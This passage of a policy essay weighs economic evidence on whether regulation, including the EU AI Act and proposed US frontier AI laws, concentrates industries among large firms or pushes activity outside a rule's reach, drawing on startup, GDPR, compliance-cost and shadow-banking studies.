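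In both models, *F* includes everything a firm pays regardless of its sales, and compliance may be a small part of that. If new rules raise total fixed costs by 10 percent, the number of firms falls by about 5 percent in the circle model and by 9 percent in Gutiérrez and Philippon's. For a company that spends $100 million training an AI model, a $1 million compliance bill adds 1 percent to fixed costs. In the circle model, a 1 percent increase would remove one firm in 200.

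The circle model also assumes that firms are identical, that all pay the full cost of a rule, and that the rule doesn't change demand. Real rules often exempt small firms, and some attract customers. *Is regulation to blame for the decline in American entrepreneurship?* (Goldschlag and Tabarrok, 2018) gives the example of restaurant hygiene rules, which may make diners more willing to try an unfamiliar restaurant. If a rule increased *L* in the same proportion as *F*, no firm would have to leave.

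### The American dispute

Most of the American evidence combines RegData, the count of restrictive words in federal rules, with Census Bureau records of business openings in each industry. The economists Bailey and Thomas published an early study of this kind in 2017. According to Chambers, McLaughlin and Sherouse (2020), in *Regulation, Entrepreneurship, and Dynamism*, they found that 10 percent more regulation went with 0.5 percent fewer firm births and 0.9 percent fewer hires between 1998 and 2011. The relationship was stronger for small firms. (The Census data actually count workplaces, so a new branch of an existing chain also counts as a birth.)

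The effect Bailey and Thomas estimated is small. The American startup rate, the number of new workplaces as a share of all workplaces, fell from 13.7 percent in 1980 to 11.7 percent just before the 2008 recession. The stock of rules would have to grow more than twentyfold to reduce the number of new firms by the same proportion at their estimated rate.

Goldschlag and Tabarrok used nearly the same data, for 75 industries from 1999 to 2013, and found no significant link between regulation and the startup rate. Both had expected a large one. They measured the whole stock of federal rules in each industry to capture any effect of accumulation. The result held when they allowed for delayed effects, for rules on an industry's suppliers and customers, and for errors in the data. They attribute this to startups declining in lightly regulated industries as well as heavily regulated ones.

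But their failure to find a link doesn't show that none exists. Their central estimate is that 10 percent more regulation is associated with a startup rate 0.06 percentage points higher, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.13 points lower to 0.26 points higher. Bailey and Thomas's estimate of 0.5 percent fewer births would lower an average startup rate of 10.6 percent by about 0.05 points, which is well inside that range, so the two studies are compatible.

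Chambers and colleagues traced the disagreement to how each team measured entry. They ran both teams' equations on the same data, using five combinations of three RegData versions and broad or narrow industry definitions. More regulation was associated with fewer births in four of the five, but only two of those results were statistically significant, one of them at a lenient threshold. The estimates ranged from 0.5 percent more births to 4 percent fewer for a 10 percent increase in rules. Four of the five results for hiring were negative and significant, while none of the five for the startup rate was significant.

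Their explanation uses two industries with startup rates of 4 and 10 percent. Goldschlag and Tabarrok's equation assumes that the same increase in rules lowers both rates by the same number of percentage points. If both rates fall by two points, the first industry loses half its new firms and the second loses a fifth. Bailey and Thomas assume that both industries lose the same proportion, which seems more natural if the added rules discourage a similar share of founders in every industry.

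The free-entry model suggests another reason for the disagreement. Suppose a tenth of the firms in an industry close each year and new ones replace them. An industry of 100 firms then gains 10 new firms a year, a startup rate of 10 percent. If fixed costs double and the industry shrinks to 71 firms, it gains about 7 new firms a year, but its startup rate is still 10 percent. The rate dips only while the industry is shrinking. Regulation could thus remove almost a third of firms and hardly affect the startup rate, which is the measure Goldschlag and Tabarrok used. They acknowledge that taxes can similarly shrink an industry without changing its rate of entry. The number of firms is the more relevant measure of whether rules concentrate AI development.

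Chambers and colleagues go further and conclude that more regulation is associated with most of the decline in the startup rate over their sample period. This is less convincing because they replace the regulation measure with regulation multiplied by the previous year's startup rate, without also including that rate separately. Startup rates vary much more from year to year than the logarithm of the rule count does, so their result may mostly reflect ordinary changes in startup rates.

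Gutiérrez and Philippon compared small and large firms within the same industry. Across all firms, they found a slightly negative effect of regulation that they couldn't distinguish from zero. But more regulation was associated with slower growth in the number of firms with 10 to 499 employees, relative to larger ones. They report that doubling regulation lowers this growth by 2.5 percent a year, although their coefficient seems to imply about 1.8. The effect was largest for firms with 10 to 19 employees, and the harm to small firms was greater in industries that spent heavily on lobbying. If rules hold back small firms but not large ones, an average over all firms will show little effect, which would help explain why the earlier studies disagreed.

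### What these regressions can show

All of these studies use fixed effects, which is much better than simply comparing different industries. An industry fixed effect removes permanent differences between industries, such as the high cost of opening a steel mill. A year fixed effect removes whatever happens to every industry at once, such as a recession. The studies then test whether entry grew more slowly than usual in industries where rules grew faster than usual.

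The regression does not account for changes within an industry that affect both rules and entry. If a new technology makes a product more complicated, regulators may write more rules while the cost of the technology itself deters newcomers, and the drop in entry will wrongly appear to be an effect of the rules. Andreas Madestam of Stockholm University raised this problem in comments printed with Goldschlag and Tabarrok's paper. Beata Javorcik of Oxford pointed out a bias in the other direction. Regulators may pay most attention to fast-growing industries, so rules and startups increase together even if the rules do harm.

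Gutiérrez and Philippon compare small and large firms in the same industry. The comparison deals with many of these problems, because both groups face the same technological change, but it fails if that change favours large firms. Gutiérrez and Philippon adjust for estimated economies of scale, but only roughly.

Year effects also remove any harm that falls equally on every industry, which is part of what critics of accumulation care about. If a tax-reporting rule discourages founders equally in every industry, the estimates won't reflect it. The studies also average over many kinds of rules, so they don't show what any particular rule does. When Goldschlag and Tabarrok estimated the effect of each of the 50 titles of the federal code separately, the results clustered around zero, some positive and some negative.

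Madestam recommended studying one large reform instead, such as the Dodd–Frank Act of 2010. That act mainly affected finance, so researchers could compare finance with other industries before and after it. Such a study would be better evidence about the effect of a new AI law than a count of restrictive words across the whole economy.

### Which firms pay the most

The studies above infer the burden on small firms from their growth. *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) tries to measure that burden directly. It rates 19,636 job tasks by how closely each relates to regulation, then applies the ratings to a government survey of about 1.2 million workplaces from 2002 to 2014. If an environmental technician spends a fifth of her time on compliance, a fifth of her wages count as a compliance cost.

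By this measure, the average firm spends between 1.3 and 3.3 percent of its wage bill on compliance, depending on how broadly one defines a regulatory task. The share rises with firm size up to about 500 employees and then falls. Firms near the peak spend a share 47 percent higher than the smallest firms and 18 percent higher than the largest. This implies that the largest firms spend a share about 25 percent higher than the smallest.

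This contradicts the simple version of the fixed-cost argument, in which the smallest firms always bear the heaviest burden. Trebbi and colleagues considered three explanations:

- **Exemptions.** Many rules apply only above a certain size, so a growing firm becomes subject to more of them. The evidence supports this as a reason for the rising part of the curve.
- **Enforcement.** Inspectors might overlook small firms, which would then have less reason to comply. To test this, Trebbi and colleagues separated the effects of changes in agencies' written requirements from those of changes in their enforcement effort. They found no sign that enforcement matters much to the shape of the curve.
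- **Scale.** Large firms can hire specialists and give them most of the compliance work. The specialists' share of this work nearly triples between firms of 50 and firms of 5,000 employees, which helps to explain the falling part of the curve.

The same pattern appears in 14 million job advertisements, where mid-sized firms ask for more compliance skills than small or large firms do for the same occupation. Firms that operate in several states also spend more of their wage bill on compliance than single-state firms of the same size, which gives some support to complaints about a patchwork of state laws.

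Exemptions protect small firms, but as a firm outgrows them, the share of its resources that goes to compliance rises. That share peaks at a size a startup has to pass through before it can compete with the largest companies. So even if regulation places a low burden on three-person firms, few of them may ever challenge the leaders.

The study probably understates the burden on new firms. It covers only existing firms, so a founder who gave up after reading the rules does not appear in the data. Trebbi and colleagues also do not separately measure the one-time cost of learning the rules and setting up a compliance system, and they leave out fees to outside lawyers, on whom small firms may rely more. They also do not try to measure the benefits of regulation.

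Their results are still hard to reconcile with Gutiérrez and Philippon's, since firms with 10 to 19 employees seem to suffer most from regulation while spending relatively little on compliance. Small firms may have thinner margins, so a smaller cost hurts them more. Or the harm may come from something other than compliance work, such as being unable to get a licence.

### Apps and websites under the GDPR

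The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) resembles AI regulation more than most of the rules in these American studies do. It imposed many duties on digital companies at once, including security measures, documentation and a stricter standard for users' consent. It applies to any company that handles the personal data of EU residents, wherever the company is based. The EU adopted it in April 2016 and began enforcing it in May 2018.

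Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store quarterly from 2016 to 2019. Exits rose from roughly 100,000 apps per quarter before the GDPR to 600,000 in the quarter when enforcement began. About a third of available apps left the store, and the number of new apps per quarter fell by 47 percent. Entry to Apple's store also fell by about half.

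In a survey of 650 German app developers, one in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed.

The apps that left were mostly little used and together had about 3 percent of total usage. They were also more intrusive than average, and to that extent the law removed the kind of app it was aimed at. Among apps that asked for at least one sensitive permission, such as access to a phone's location or contacts, 30 percent left within a quarter, compared with 16 percent of those that asked for none.

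The apps that never launched were probably a greater loss. Developers can rarely predict which apps will succeed, so a cost that deters half of them also deters many who would have done well. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40 percent, almost as much as the number of new apps overall. Janßen and colleagues estimate that the fall in entry would eventually reduce the value users get from apps by 32 percent, or by about 17 percent if developers can partly predict success.

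The study's greatest weakness is that it has no comparison group. Apps from developers in six distant countries, including India, Japan and Russia, left at about the same rate as European ones. Janßen and colleagues take this as a sign of the GDPR's global reach. It could also mean that something else drove out apps everywhere, and Google had removed more than 700,000 apps for breaking its rules in 2017. But the timing of the exits, the higher exit rate among intrusive apps and the survey suggest that the law had a large effect, even if its exact size is uncertain.

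Janßen and colleagues also value privacy narrowly. They compare a loss of about $29 per user a year with a privacy gain of between $1 and $11. The loss comes from a price estimate that they say they do not rely on heavily, and it would be about $16 if developers can partly predict success. The gain includes only the fall in the number of sensitive permissions that apps request, not other possible benefits such as fewer data breaches. They hesitate to judge the GDPR as a whole from these results.

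This kind of omission could matter much more with AI. People choose the apps they use and bear some of the risk to their own data. But if an AI model helps someone make a weapon, most of the victims will never have used the model, so an estimate based on users' choices would leave out the value of preventing the attack.

The GDPR also affected competition among the companies that supply websites with tools for advertising and measuring traffic. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied about 27,000 websites and found that they used fewer of these vendors after enforcement began, while the vendor market became more concentrated. But the fall in vendor use was short-lived, as Johnson (2022) notes in his literature review, *Economic Research on Privacy Regulation*. A study that ended a few weeks after enforcement began would have missed the recovery. If the market became more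 concentrated because websites dropped small vendors, concentration should have eased as they added vendors again.

Johnson concludes in his review that most research on the GDPR, though not all, finds harm to firms. Investors put less money into technology startups, and small firms generally suffered more than large ones. He also warns that companies complied to very different degrees, so the measured effects may be a poor guide to what the law would do if everyone obeyed it. Far fewer studies look at benefits to consumers, which are harder to measure, although some show that companies collected less data.

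By September 2022, regulators had publicly issued 1,279 fines worth about €2 billion. Most were for €10,000 or less, and the seven largest all went to Amazon, Meta or Google. Yet the law hurt small firms more than large ones, which suggests that the cost of complying, or the fear of getting it wrong, did more damage than the fines themselves.

None of this shows that risky activity moved to less scrutinized places. An app that disappeared from Google's store may have shut down, or its developer may have started distributing it through a website that nobody checks, and the store's data can't distinguish the two. Moving the company abroad would not have let the developer avoid the GDPR, which applies to any app with European users.

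### Why a large firm might want a costly rule

A large firm can profit from a rule it also has to obey if the rule's fixed costs drive out small competitors. Economists call this *raising rivals' costs*.

Suppose the hiring-software company with a million customers has ten small rivals with 6,000 customers each. Suppose also that the $160,000 annual cost of compliance forces all ten to close. If half of their 60,000 customers switch to the large company, it earns an extra $600,000 a year, or $440,000 after paying its own compliance costs.

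A rule's effect on small firms depends largely on whether its cost grows with sales. A rule that cost $1 per customer would cost the large company $1 million a year and each of the ten small ones only $6,000, so all ten would probably survive. A large firm that wants to weaken its rivals should therefore prefer audits, filings and licences to taxes or duties that grow with sales.

An established firm should favor one-time hurdles it has already cleared over rules that raise every firm's running costs. In Gutiérrez and Philippon's model, doubling the cost of entry doubles the value of each existing firm, because newcomers stay away until profits are high enough to repay the larger cost. Raising every firm's yearly running costs doesn't increase the value of existing firms, because some firms leave and the rest earn just enough extra to cover the new cost.

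The data fit the idea that large firms now shape rules to their advantage. Before 2000, big increases in regulation had little effect on the profits of established companies. In the most recent decade studied, profit margins rose after such increases by about 4 percentage points relative to other industries, from an average of about 13 percent. This evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive, since one version of the test uses only the industry with the largest increase each year, or about ten cases per decade.

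Lobbying is also hard to interpret, because a company may lobby to soften a rule it never wanted. Gutiérrez and Philippon therefore looked at lobbying that seemed to result from companies having more cash to spend, rather than from a new threat of regulation. This lobbying also went with slower growth in the number of small firms. But they acknowledge that a company's cash is related to its industry's other circumstances, so the test can't rule out every innocent explanation.

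The strategy works only if the rule drives out or deters rivals. If the rule exempts small firms, as many do, the large company pays the whole cost and gains no customers. An exemption therefore weakens the profit motive for lobbying, at least until the exempt firms grow too large to qualify. The large company may still support the rule for other reasons, such as wanting equally large competitors to take the same precautions.

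## Whether AI rules favour the largest developers

Few companies were developing frontier AI even before any law regulated it. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) counted only ten models trained with more than 10^24 operations, made by six private companies. The EU adopted its AI Act the following year, and California passed the first American frontier AI statute in 2025, so neither law can have caused the small number of developers.

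The price of hardware explains it much better. The Future Society, a think tank that wanted the Act to be stricter, estimated that building a model with 10^25 operations took an investment of about €234 million, excluding the cost of acquiring data. Chips and other equipment made up 82 percent of this, a year's wages nearly 18 percent, and electricity the rest. Complying with the strictest draft of the Act would have added about 0.4 percent.

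Frontier systems remain expensive. Ball and Ramakrishnan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2025), estimate that each costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars and that five to ten American firms make them. But a fixed amount of computation has become cheaper. Only two of the ten models in the 2023 count had used more than 10^25 operations, while a later policy brief from the think tank interface put the number of such models at about 33. The AI Act evidently didn't stop this growth, though nobody knows how many models there would have been without it.

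Rules could matter more as computing gets cheaper. If the cost of building a given model fell by 90 percent and the duties stayed the same, compliance costs would rise from 0.4 percent to about 4 percent of the investment.

### What compliance costs

The Future Society's estimate for a model trained with 10^24 operations assumes five extra staff for three months at San Francisco salaries (€362,500), an outside evaluation (€101,000), and technical documentation with a quality management system (€360,000). Larger models need more testing, but the total rises slowly.

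| Training computation | Total investment | Compliance cost | Compliance as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | €61 million | €0.82 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 operations | €234 million | €0.98 million | 0.42% |
| 10^26 operations | €1,993 million | €1.41 million | 0.07% |

Investment in the largest model is 33 times that in the smallest, but the compliance cost is only 72 percent higher. The critics are therefore right that the cost is mostly fixed and proportionally larger for smaller developers. The Future Society can still call it negligible, because compliance costs even the smallest developer in the table little more than 1 percent of its investment.

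These figures are probably too low. They cover one article of the European Parliament's draft, not the final Act, and assume that developers would do much of the safety work anyway. They also compare compliance with the full price of the chips, which a company can reuse for its next model. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) cites an estimate of tens of millions of euros for training a model with 10^25 operations. The same duties would cost about 3 percent of a €30 million training run.

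The largest omitted cost may be delay. Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August 2026, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026). If a licensing rule delayed a release by 60 days and cost a company of that size 1 percent of its revenue over the period, the company would lose about $107 million, roughly a hundred times The Future Society's figure for compliance costs. The cost of delay grows with sales, unlike the cost of an audit, but a startup with four months of cash left might not survive a 60-day delay.

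Estimated compliance costs for smaller AI products are proportionally much higher. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites costs of up to €400,000 for bringing a system or model into line with the AI Act, and up to 17 percent of development costs. According to The Future Society, the European Commission's impact assessment estimated that a quality management system would cost about €330,000 and technical documentation for a high-risk system would cost €20,000 to €30,000.

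The highest figure comes from PerceptIn, the self-driving startup whose compliance costs Richardson and Tanenblatt cite at the start of their argument. Kennedy School Review's *Why Compliance Costs of AI Commercialization May Be Holding Start-Ups Back* gives the company's first-hand account. The $10,000 budget was for a pilot in one European city, where the company had to plan for 40 risk scenarios and spent $200,000. The $344,000 is an average across its projects in several countries.

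PerceptIn incurred some of its other costs because there were too few rules. In China, the company spent $300,000 a year on simulated tests because the authorities had no detailed testing standards. In Japan, it spent $500,000 on promotion and preparation, partly to win officials' confidence. A clear law might have reduced both costs. Neither figure is much help in estimating what a frontier developer pays to publish a safety framework.

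Official figures for the American state laws are scarcer. O'Keefe and Frazier cite California's estimate that businesses would spend about $55 billion on initial compliance with its consumer privacy act, but they give no figure for SB 53, the state's frontier AI law. The privacy act's total is a poor guide to the cost of SB 53, because the privacy act applies to businesses throughout the economy and SB 53 binds a handful of AI developers.

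### Which firms have to pay

A new duty can favour either large or small developers, depending on which companies the law covers. Suppose the duty costs $5 million a year, several times The Future Society's estimate. That is 0.5 percent of the budget of a company with $1 billion and 50 percent for a company with $10 million. The smaller company will probably stop developing models if the law covers both. If the law exempts it, only the larger one pays.

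For the leading laboratories, $5 million is trivial. It is less than 0.01 percent of Anthropic's yearly revenue at the August rate, and since all the laboratories pay about the same, it gives none of them much of an advantage over the others. Some federal proposals would mainly regulate the largest developers. *The Great American AI Act* (2026), by the law firm McGuireWoods, describes a draft bill whose mandatory duties apply mainly to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The firm expects the bill to affect relatively few companies.

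A company that has just passed the $500 million line would spend 1 percent of its revenue, or about $5 million, on the duty. At a 20 percent margin, it would need another $25 million in sales to cover that cost, so only a company that expected to end up between $500 million and $525 million would gain by keeping its revenue below the line. A successful AI company can grow through that range quickly. Anthropic's revenue rate increased more than sevenfold between the end of 2025 and August 2026.

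Compute thresholds can also catch companies that have investors but hardly any sales. O'Keefe and Frazier defend these thresholds partly by arguing that 10^26 operations cost about $100 million in 2023, so any company that used that many would have plenty of capital. But the cost falls as chips improve. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, addressed this by covering only models that also cost more than $100 million to train. The EU Act has no such minimum. But for a European startup that spends €30 million training a model just above the threshold, the duties would add about 3 percent to the cost of the training run, which is noticeable but unlikely to decide whether the startup survives.

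*Downstream developers*, who modify or build on a model that someone else trained, have the most to lose from broad rules. The seller of a hiring tool, for instance, may come under the EU's rules for high-risk systems. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) explains that the seller must comply independently even if its supplier has signed the EU's code of practice. A €360,000 bill for quality management and documentation would add 36 percent to the cost of a tool that took €1 million to develop, but only 0.36 percent to the cost of one that took €100 million.

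Large laboratories also have the advantage of knowing their own models. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) notes that a downstream developer may know too little about the underlying model to find and reduce its risks. A laboratory that sold its own hiring tool would already have that information. Williams and colleagues therefore prefer to start with duties on the original developers, adding targeted duties for downstream developers only where they can still raise risk to an unacceptable level. They acknowledge that this could also hurt small firms, because a laboratory that is responsible for other people's modifications may forbid too many of them.

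Some American legislation also leaves the boundary between frontier and downstream developers unclear. Under the July version of Representative Trahan's bill, *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), as under the Illinois law, a ten-person firm that lightly adapted someone else's very large model might count as a frontier developer.

Europe has begun to offer more relief. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) accepts that accumulated rules have sometimes harmed competitiveness, and announces a "Digital Fitness Check" of the combined effect of the EU's digital laws. The Commission's Digital Omnibus would relieve mid-sized companies, which Mondaq's *The EU Digital Omnibus Proposal* describes as those with fewer than 750 employees and less than €150 million in revenue. This would help firms with around 500 employees, which spend the largest share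 of wages on compliance in the American data.

Simpler documentation is expected to save €225 million a year, according to eeNews Europe's *EU digital package promises €155b in savings*. Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) calls the package's savings estimates "overly simplistic and one-sided" and objects that the Commission did not fully assess the package's effects. Actual spending will be a better guide than either, but there is little to measure so far because the Act's enforcement framework and its transparency duties for AI systems took effect only on 2 August 2026 (Slaughter and May, 2026).

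### Whether developers stay below the thresholds

If developers found the duties expensive, some of them would probably train models just small enough to avoid them. Good evidence of this would be a pattern economists call *bunching*, with an unusual number of models slightly below 10^25 or 10^26 operations and a gap just above.

Yew and colleagues describe several ways to stay under the EU's threshold. A company could distil a large model by training a smaller one to imitate it, then release only the smaller one. It could spread training over many devices, making the computation hard to measure. It could also report only the benchmarks on which its model looks weak, since the Commission can use benchmark results to decide whether a model poses systemic risk.

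These are hypotheses. In June 2025, Yew and colleagues found little documentation of anyone avoiding the Act in practice. They supported their list mostly with examples from other industries and presented no data on bunching. The growth to about 33 models above the EU threshold suggests that the duties did not deter most developers who could afford to cross it, although some of those training runs probably began before the duties applied.

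Bunching would also be hard to recognise. Many companies do not publish how much computation they use, and a company may stay below a threshold because better methods let it build the same model with less. A convincing test would compare models trained before and after each law and check whether the gap appeared at 10^25 operations in Europe and at 10^26 in the United States.

### The capture charge

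*Regulatory capture* is when regulated firms shape the rules to their own advantage. David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI czar and now co-chair of the president's science and technology council, has repeatedly accused Anthropic of it. In August 2026 he said an AI regulator would be a "DMV for AI", with long queues of models awaiting approval. DMVs are the American offices that issue driving licences.

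He renewed the charge after Anthropic's chief executive published a plan for federal legislation at the end of November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators placed inside companies, limits on how fast AI systems can improve their successors, and a way to slow the most advanced models. Under the plan, the government could block a training run as well as a release. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calls this power close to a licence to train, since an agency could stop a run even without an imminent danger.

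Sacks objects to the plan's fixed costs. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes him as saying that big laboratories can absorb these costs, especially if they sell a single family of models, but that the plan fails for "the long tail of small custom models" that businesses are building. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, similarly argues that rules designed for a company of Anthropic's size are barriers to a ten-person startup.

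Amodei had already answered much of this in an August post reproduced by The Code. He says Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. His examples are SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold and tests that are stricter for frontier models than for others. His claim that SB 53 completely exempts companies below the threshold is too strong, because a developer that trains with more than 10^26 operations has some duties whatever its revenue. He also thinks AI concentrates economic power by itself, since powerful models take so much computing to train and run.

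Amodei's argument is stronger for the laws already in force, because a rule that covers only companies of Anthropic's size is not a barrier to a ten-person startup. Sacks's point about custom models applies only if a law treats fine-tuning a large model as training one, which is possible under the wording in Illinois and the FRONTIER Act.

The November plan is harder to defend on these grounds. According to Parekh, Amodei now prefers thresholds based on what a model can do rather than limits on computing. A small company that reached a dangerous capability cheaply would need matching safeguards, however little revenue it had. There may be good safety reasons for this, but the exemption for small firms would shrink as powerful models became cheaper to build. The burden would be lighter if the rules always applied only to the few most capable models, which Amodei seems to favour in his August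 post.

Kahn compares AI to restaurants, which are heavily regulated, yet San Francisco has more than 3,000 of them. He concedes that large chains may comply more cheaply, but argues that the public is better off with food safety rules. The comparison is a fair defence of regulation in general, but it is less reassuring about competition, because losing one restaurant in 3,000 makes little difference to a city, whereas the United States has only five to ten frontier developers.

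Instead of an approval regime, Sacks would rely on product liability, which lets people harmed by a product sue its maker. Constantin (2026) points out in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Europe has already chosen strict product liability, with rules that start on 9 December 2026. Liability grows with the harm a company does, so it imposes a smaller fixed cost on small firms than an approval regime would. But it does little to deter a company that could never pay for the damage. Amodei's plan would keep liability and add regulation.

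Other critics think Anthropic asks for too little. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress, and safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already under consideration there. The Next Web reported that the bill would have required no licence for evaluators, let the government block a model only if it showed a court an imminent catastrophic risk, and overridden some state laws. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

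This kind of capture differs from the one Sacks describes. A company can benefit from strict rules that its rivals can't afford to follow, or from weak rules that help it avoid stricter ones. The leaked bill fits the second case better, since duties that cost little to meet drive out few competitors. The November plan would give the government considerably more power than the leaked bill would, including the power to stop training even when there is no imminent risk.

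The industry's lobbying also suggests that the companies do not see every rule as helping them. The law professor Zephyr Teachout, in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), accuses AI companies of seeking a ban on enforcing state AI laws, a new federal agency to license large models, and immunity from antitrust law. The companies would have little reason to seek the ban if state rules protected them from competition. Teachout's explanation is that new regulators are easier to control than old ones. She wants to keep enforcement by state attorneys general and private lawsuits, so that a company that captured the federal agency could still be held to the law. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, also wants regulation but warns against letting Anthropic and OpenAI design it.

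Teachout treats the industry as more united than it is. Amodei publicly opposed the 2025 attempt to override state AI laws, and his plan would let states go further than a federal law in most areas. A company's motives are also hard to establish, since it might ask for audits out of concern for safety or to protect itself from competition. It is more useful to check whom a bill covers, whether the cost of complying grows with a company's sales, and who appoints the auditor.

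### What concentration does to risk

A few large developers are easier to supervise than hundreds of small ones. If a regulator has 40 qualified evaluators, it can put eight in each of five companies but not even one in each of a hundred. Agreements among a few companies are also simpler. Six companies could accept the White House's voluntary accord within weeks of Amodei's first call for a slowdown, and any of them can notice if another breaks it.

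Having fewer developers may also reduce racing, because a company with no close rival can take longer over testing. But two evenly matched companies could race as hard as ten, and the current leaders seem to feel pressure. VandeHei and Allen interpret the leaders' appeals for regulation as an admission that they trust neither themselves nor each other in an open race.

Competition can also improve safety. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which companies copy each other's good practices to attract staff and customers. When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is his account of his own company, but the mechanism is plausible. It requires rivals, because recruits can only reward a safer company if they have a choice of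 employers.

Whether more developers mean more danger depends on the kind of harm. Suppose each developer has a 5 percent chance each year of releasing a model with a severe hidden flaw, independently of the others. If one company supplies everybody, the chance that every user depends on a flawed model is 5 percent. If four companies share the market equally, the chance that all four release a flawed model in the same year is 1 in 160,000, but the chance that at least one does is 18.5 percent.

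Having four developers instead of one is safer when a flaw disrupts only a company's own customers, as an outage does. The average number of people affected is the same, but a total breakdown is far less likely. If a flaw in any single model could harm everyone, perhaps by helping someone make a biological weapon, having four developers makes that harm nearly four times as likely. Real companies use similar methods and may make the same mistakes, so a joint failure is more likely than this calculation implies. Closer supervision of a single developer might also reduce its 5 percent chance of a flaw.

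Dependence on a few companies has already caused trouble that did not come from a flaw in any model. After the Trump administration temporarily restricted Anthropic in June 2026, the British government began to assess how losing access to the leading American models would affect the country's economy and security, according to a Financial Times report that Kahn relays. It worried that even a short interruption could lower productivity and leave British companies more exposed to AI-enabled cyberattacks. One government's decision would matter less if there were more suppliers in more countries.

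Concentration also gives the remaining companies political power. Teachout fears that companies free to collude would form a cartel and escape the ordinary pressure of liability. Sacks, who disagrees with her on most other points, also thinks frontier AI is "too powerful to centralize". A company large enough to influence the law can weaken the supervision that concentration was supposed to make easier.

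Regulators may also come to depend on the companies for information, because outsiders learn what a laboratory's unreleased models can do mostly when the laboratory discloses it or an employee talks. VandeHei and Allen report that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees believe their companies' most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release. Journalists published this concern within days of Amodei's essay, which confirmed part of it, so the companies' size and fame did help outsiders learn of it.

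This would depend less on luck if evaluators had the same access as employees. Anthropic has begun to work with some evaluators on these terms, and Parekh compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work on site. But if only a few companies build frontier models, most people who understand the models well will have worked for one of those companies or hope to. A regulator would have to hire from that group to check what the companies tell it.

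## How regulated activity has moved in other industries

Displacement is harder to measure than industry concentration because activity that escapes a rule may leave no records, while the firms that survive concentration still file accounts and attract journalists. Economists have measured displacement best where somebody counts the activity both inside and outside the rule's scope, as with American mortgages, carbon emissions and used car batteries. Their results range from a very large shift to no detectable shift.

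### Five ways out of a rule

Activity can leave a rule's reach in five ways:

- A firm moves. Some Italian companies covered by Europe's carbon market expanded production at their foreign subsidiaries, according to research summarised by Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies*.
- A firm stays, but a rival outside the rule wins its customers. After 2008, American homebuyers increasingly borrowed from mortgage companies that bank regulators do not supervise.
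- A firm stays small or relabels its product. French labour law adds many duties at 50 employees, and unusually many French firms have 49. Chinese banks sold savers "wealth management products", which resembled deposits but escaped many of the rules on deposits. Seru (2019), in *Regulating Banks in the Era of Fintech Shadow Banks*, cites work that attributes their rapid growth partly to regulation.
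- A firm continues the activity without releasing anything to outsiders. For decades, an American company that sold a diagnostic test kit needed the Food and Drug Administration's permission, while a laboratory that ran a test of its own design in-house generally did not. Theranos, the blood-testing company that collapsed after journalists exposed its unreliable results, ran most of its tests this way.
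- A firm breaks the rule and hides it. The world banned production of CFC-11, a gas that destroys ozone, from 2010. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions were rising again, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China.

A firm that hides a violation is still covered by the law, but the hidden activity escapes scrutiny as much as if it had moved. Scientists found the CFC-11 producers only because instruments hundreds of miles away could detect the gas.

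Most of the research concerns firms that relocate or lose customers to rivals the rules don't cover, because trade statistics and lending records capture these shifts. Those sources show little of what firms do in-house or in secret, so the research probably understates total displacement.

### Mortgage lending after 2008

After the financial crisis, American regulators made banks hold more capital against their loans, and banks paid heavily to settle lawsuits over old mortgages. Much of their mortgage business went to *shadow banks*, lenders that take no deposits and so fall outside most bank regulation. Shadow banks made 39 percent of new home-purchase loans in 2008 and about two-thirds in 2022, according to the Financial Stability Oversight Council's *Report on Nonbank Mortgage Servicing* (2024). Their share of servicing, the work of collecting payments and passing them on to investors,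 rose from 4 to 54 percent.

The best-known study of why lending moved to shadow banks is by Greg Buchak, Gregor Matvos, Tomasz Piskorski and Amit Seru (2018). They used the variation in pressure on banks from county to county. Only banks that came out of the crisis short of capital had to cut back to meet the new requirements, so if regulation displaces lending, shadow banks should have gained more in the counties where those banks operated.

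The four economists repeated the test with three other sources of pressure: a rule that made it costlier for banks to hold servicing rights, lawsuits over past lending, and the transfer of some lenders to a different supervisor. Each time, banks retreated further where the pressure was greater, and shadow banks filled part of the gap. House prices had often collapsed in counties with weak banks, so differences among borrowers could explain one of the four results, but they are less likely to explain all of them.

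Comparing counties doesn't show how much of the national shift regulation explains, so the study used a model of the mortgage market that treats regulation and technology as separate causes. The published version attributes roughly 60 percent of shadow banks' growth to regulation and 30 percent to technology, such as online applications. Chicago Booth's *What's Driving the Growth in 'Shadow Banking'* reports that a 2017 draft attributed as much as 55 percent to regulation and 35 percent to technology. The estimates are close, but the same team produced both using similar methods, so their agreement is only modest reassurance.

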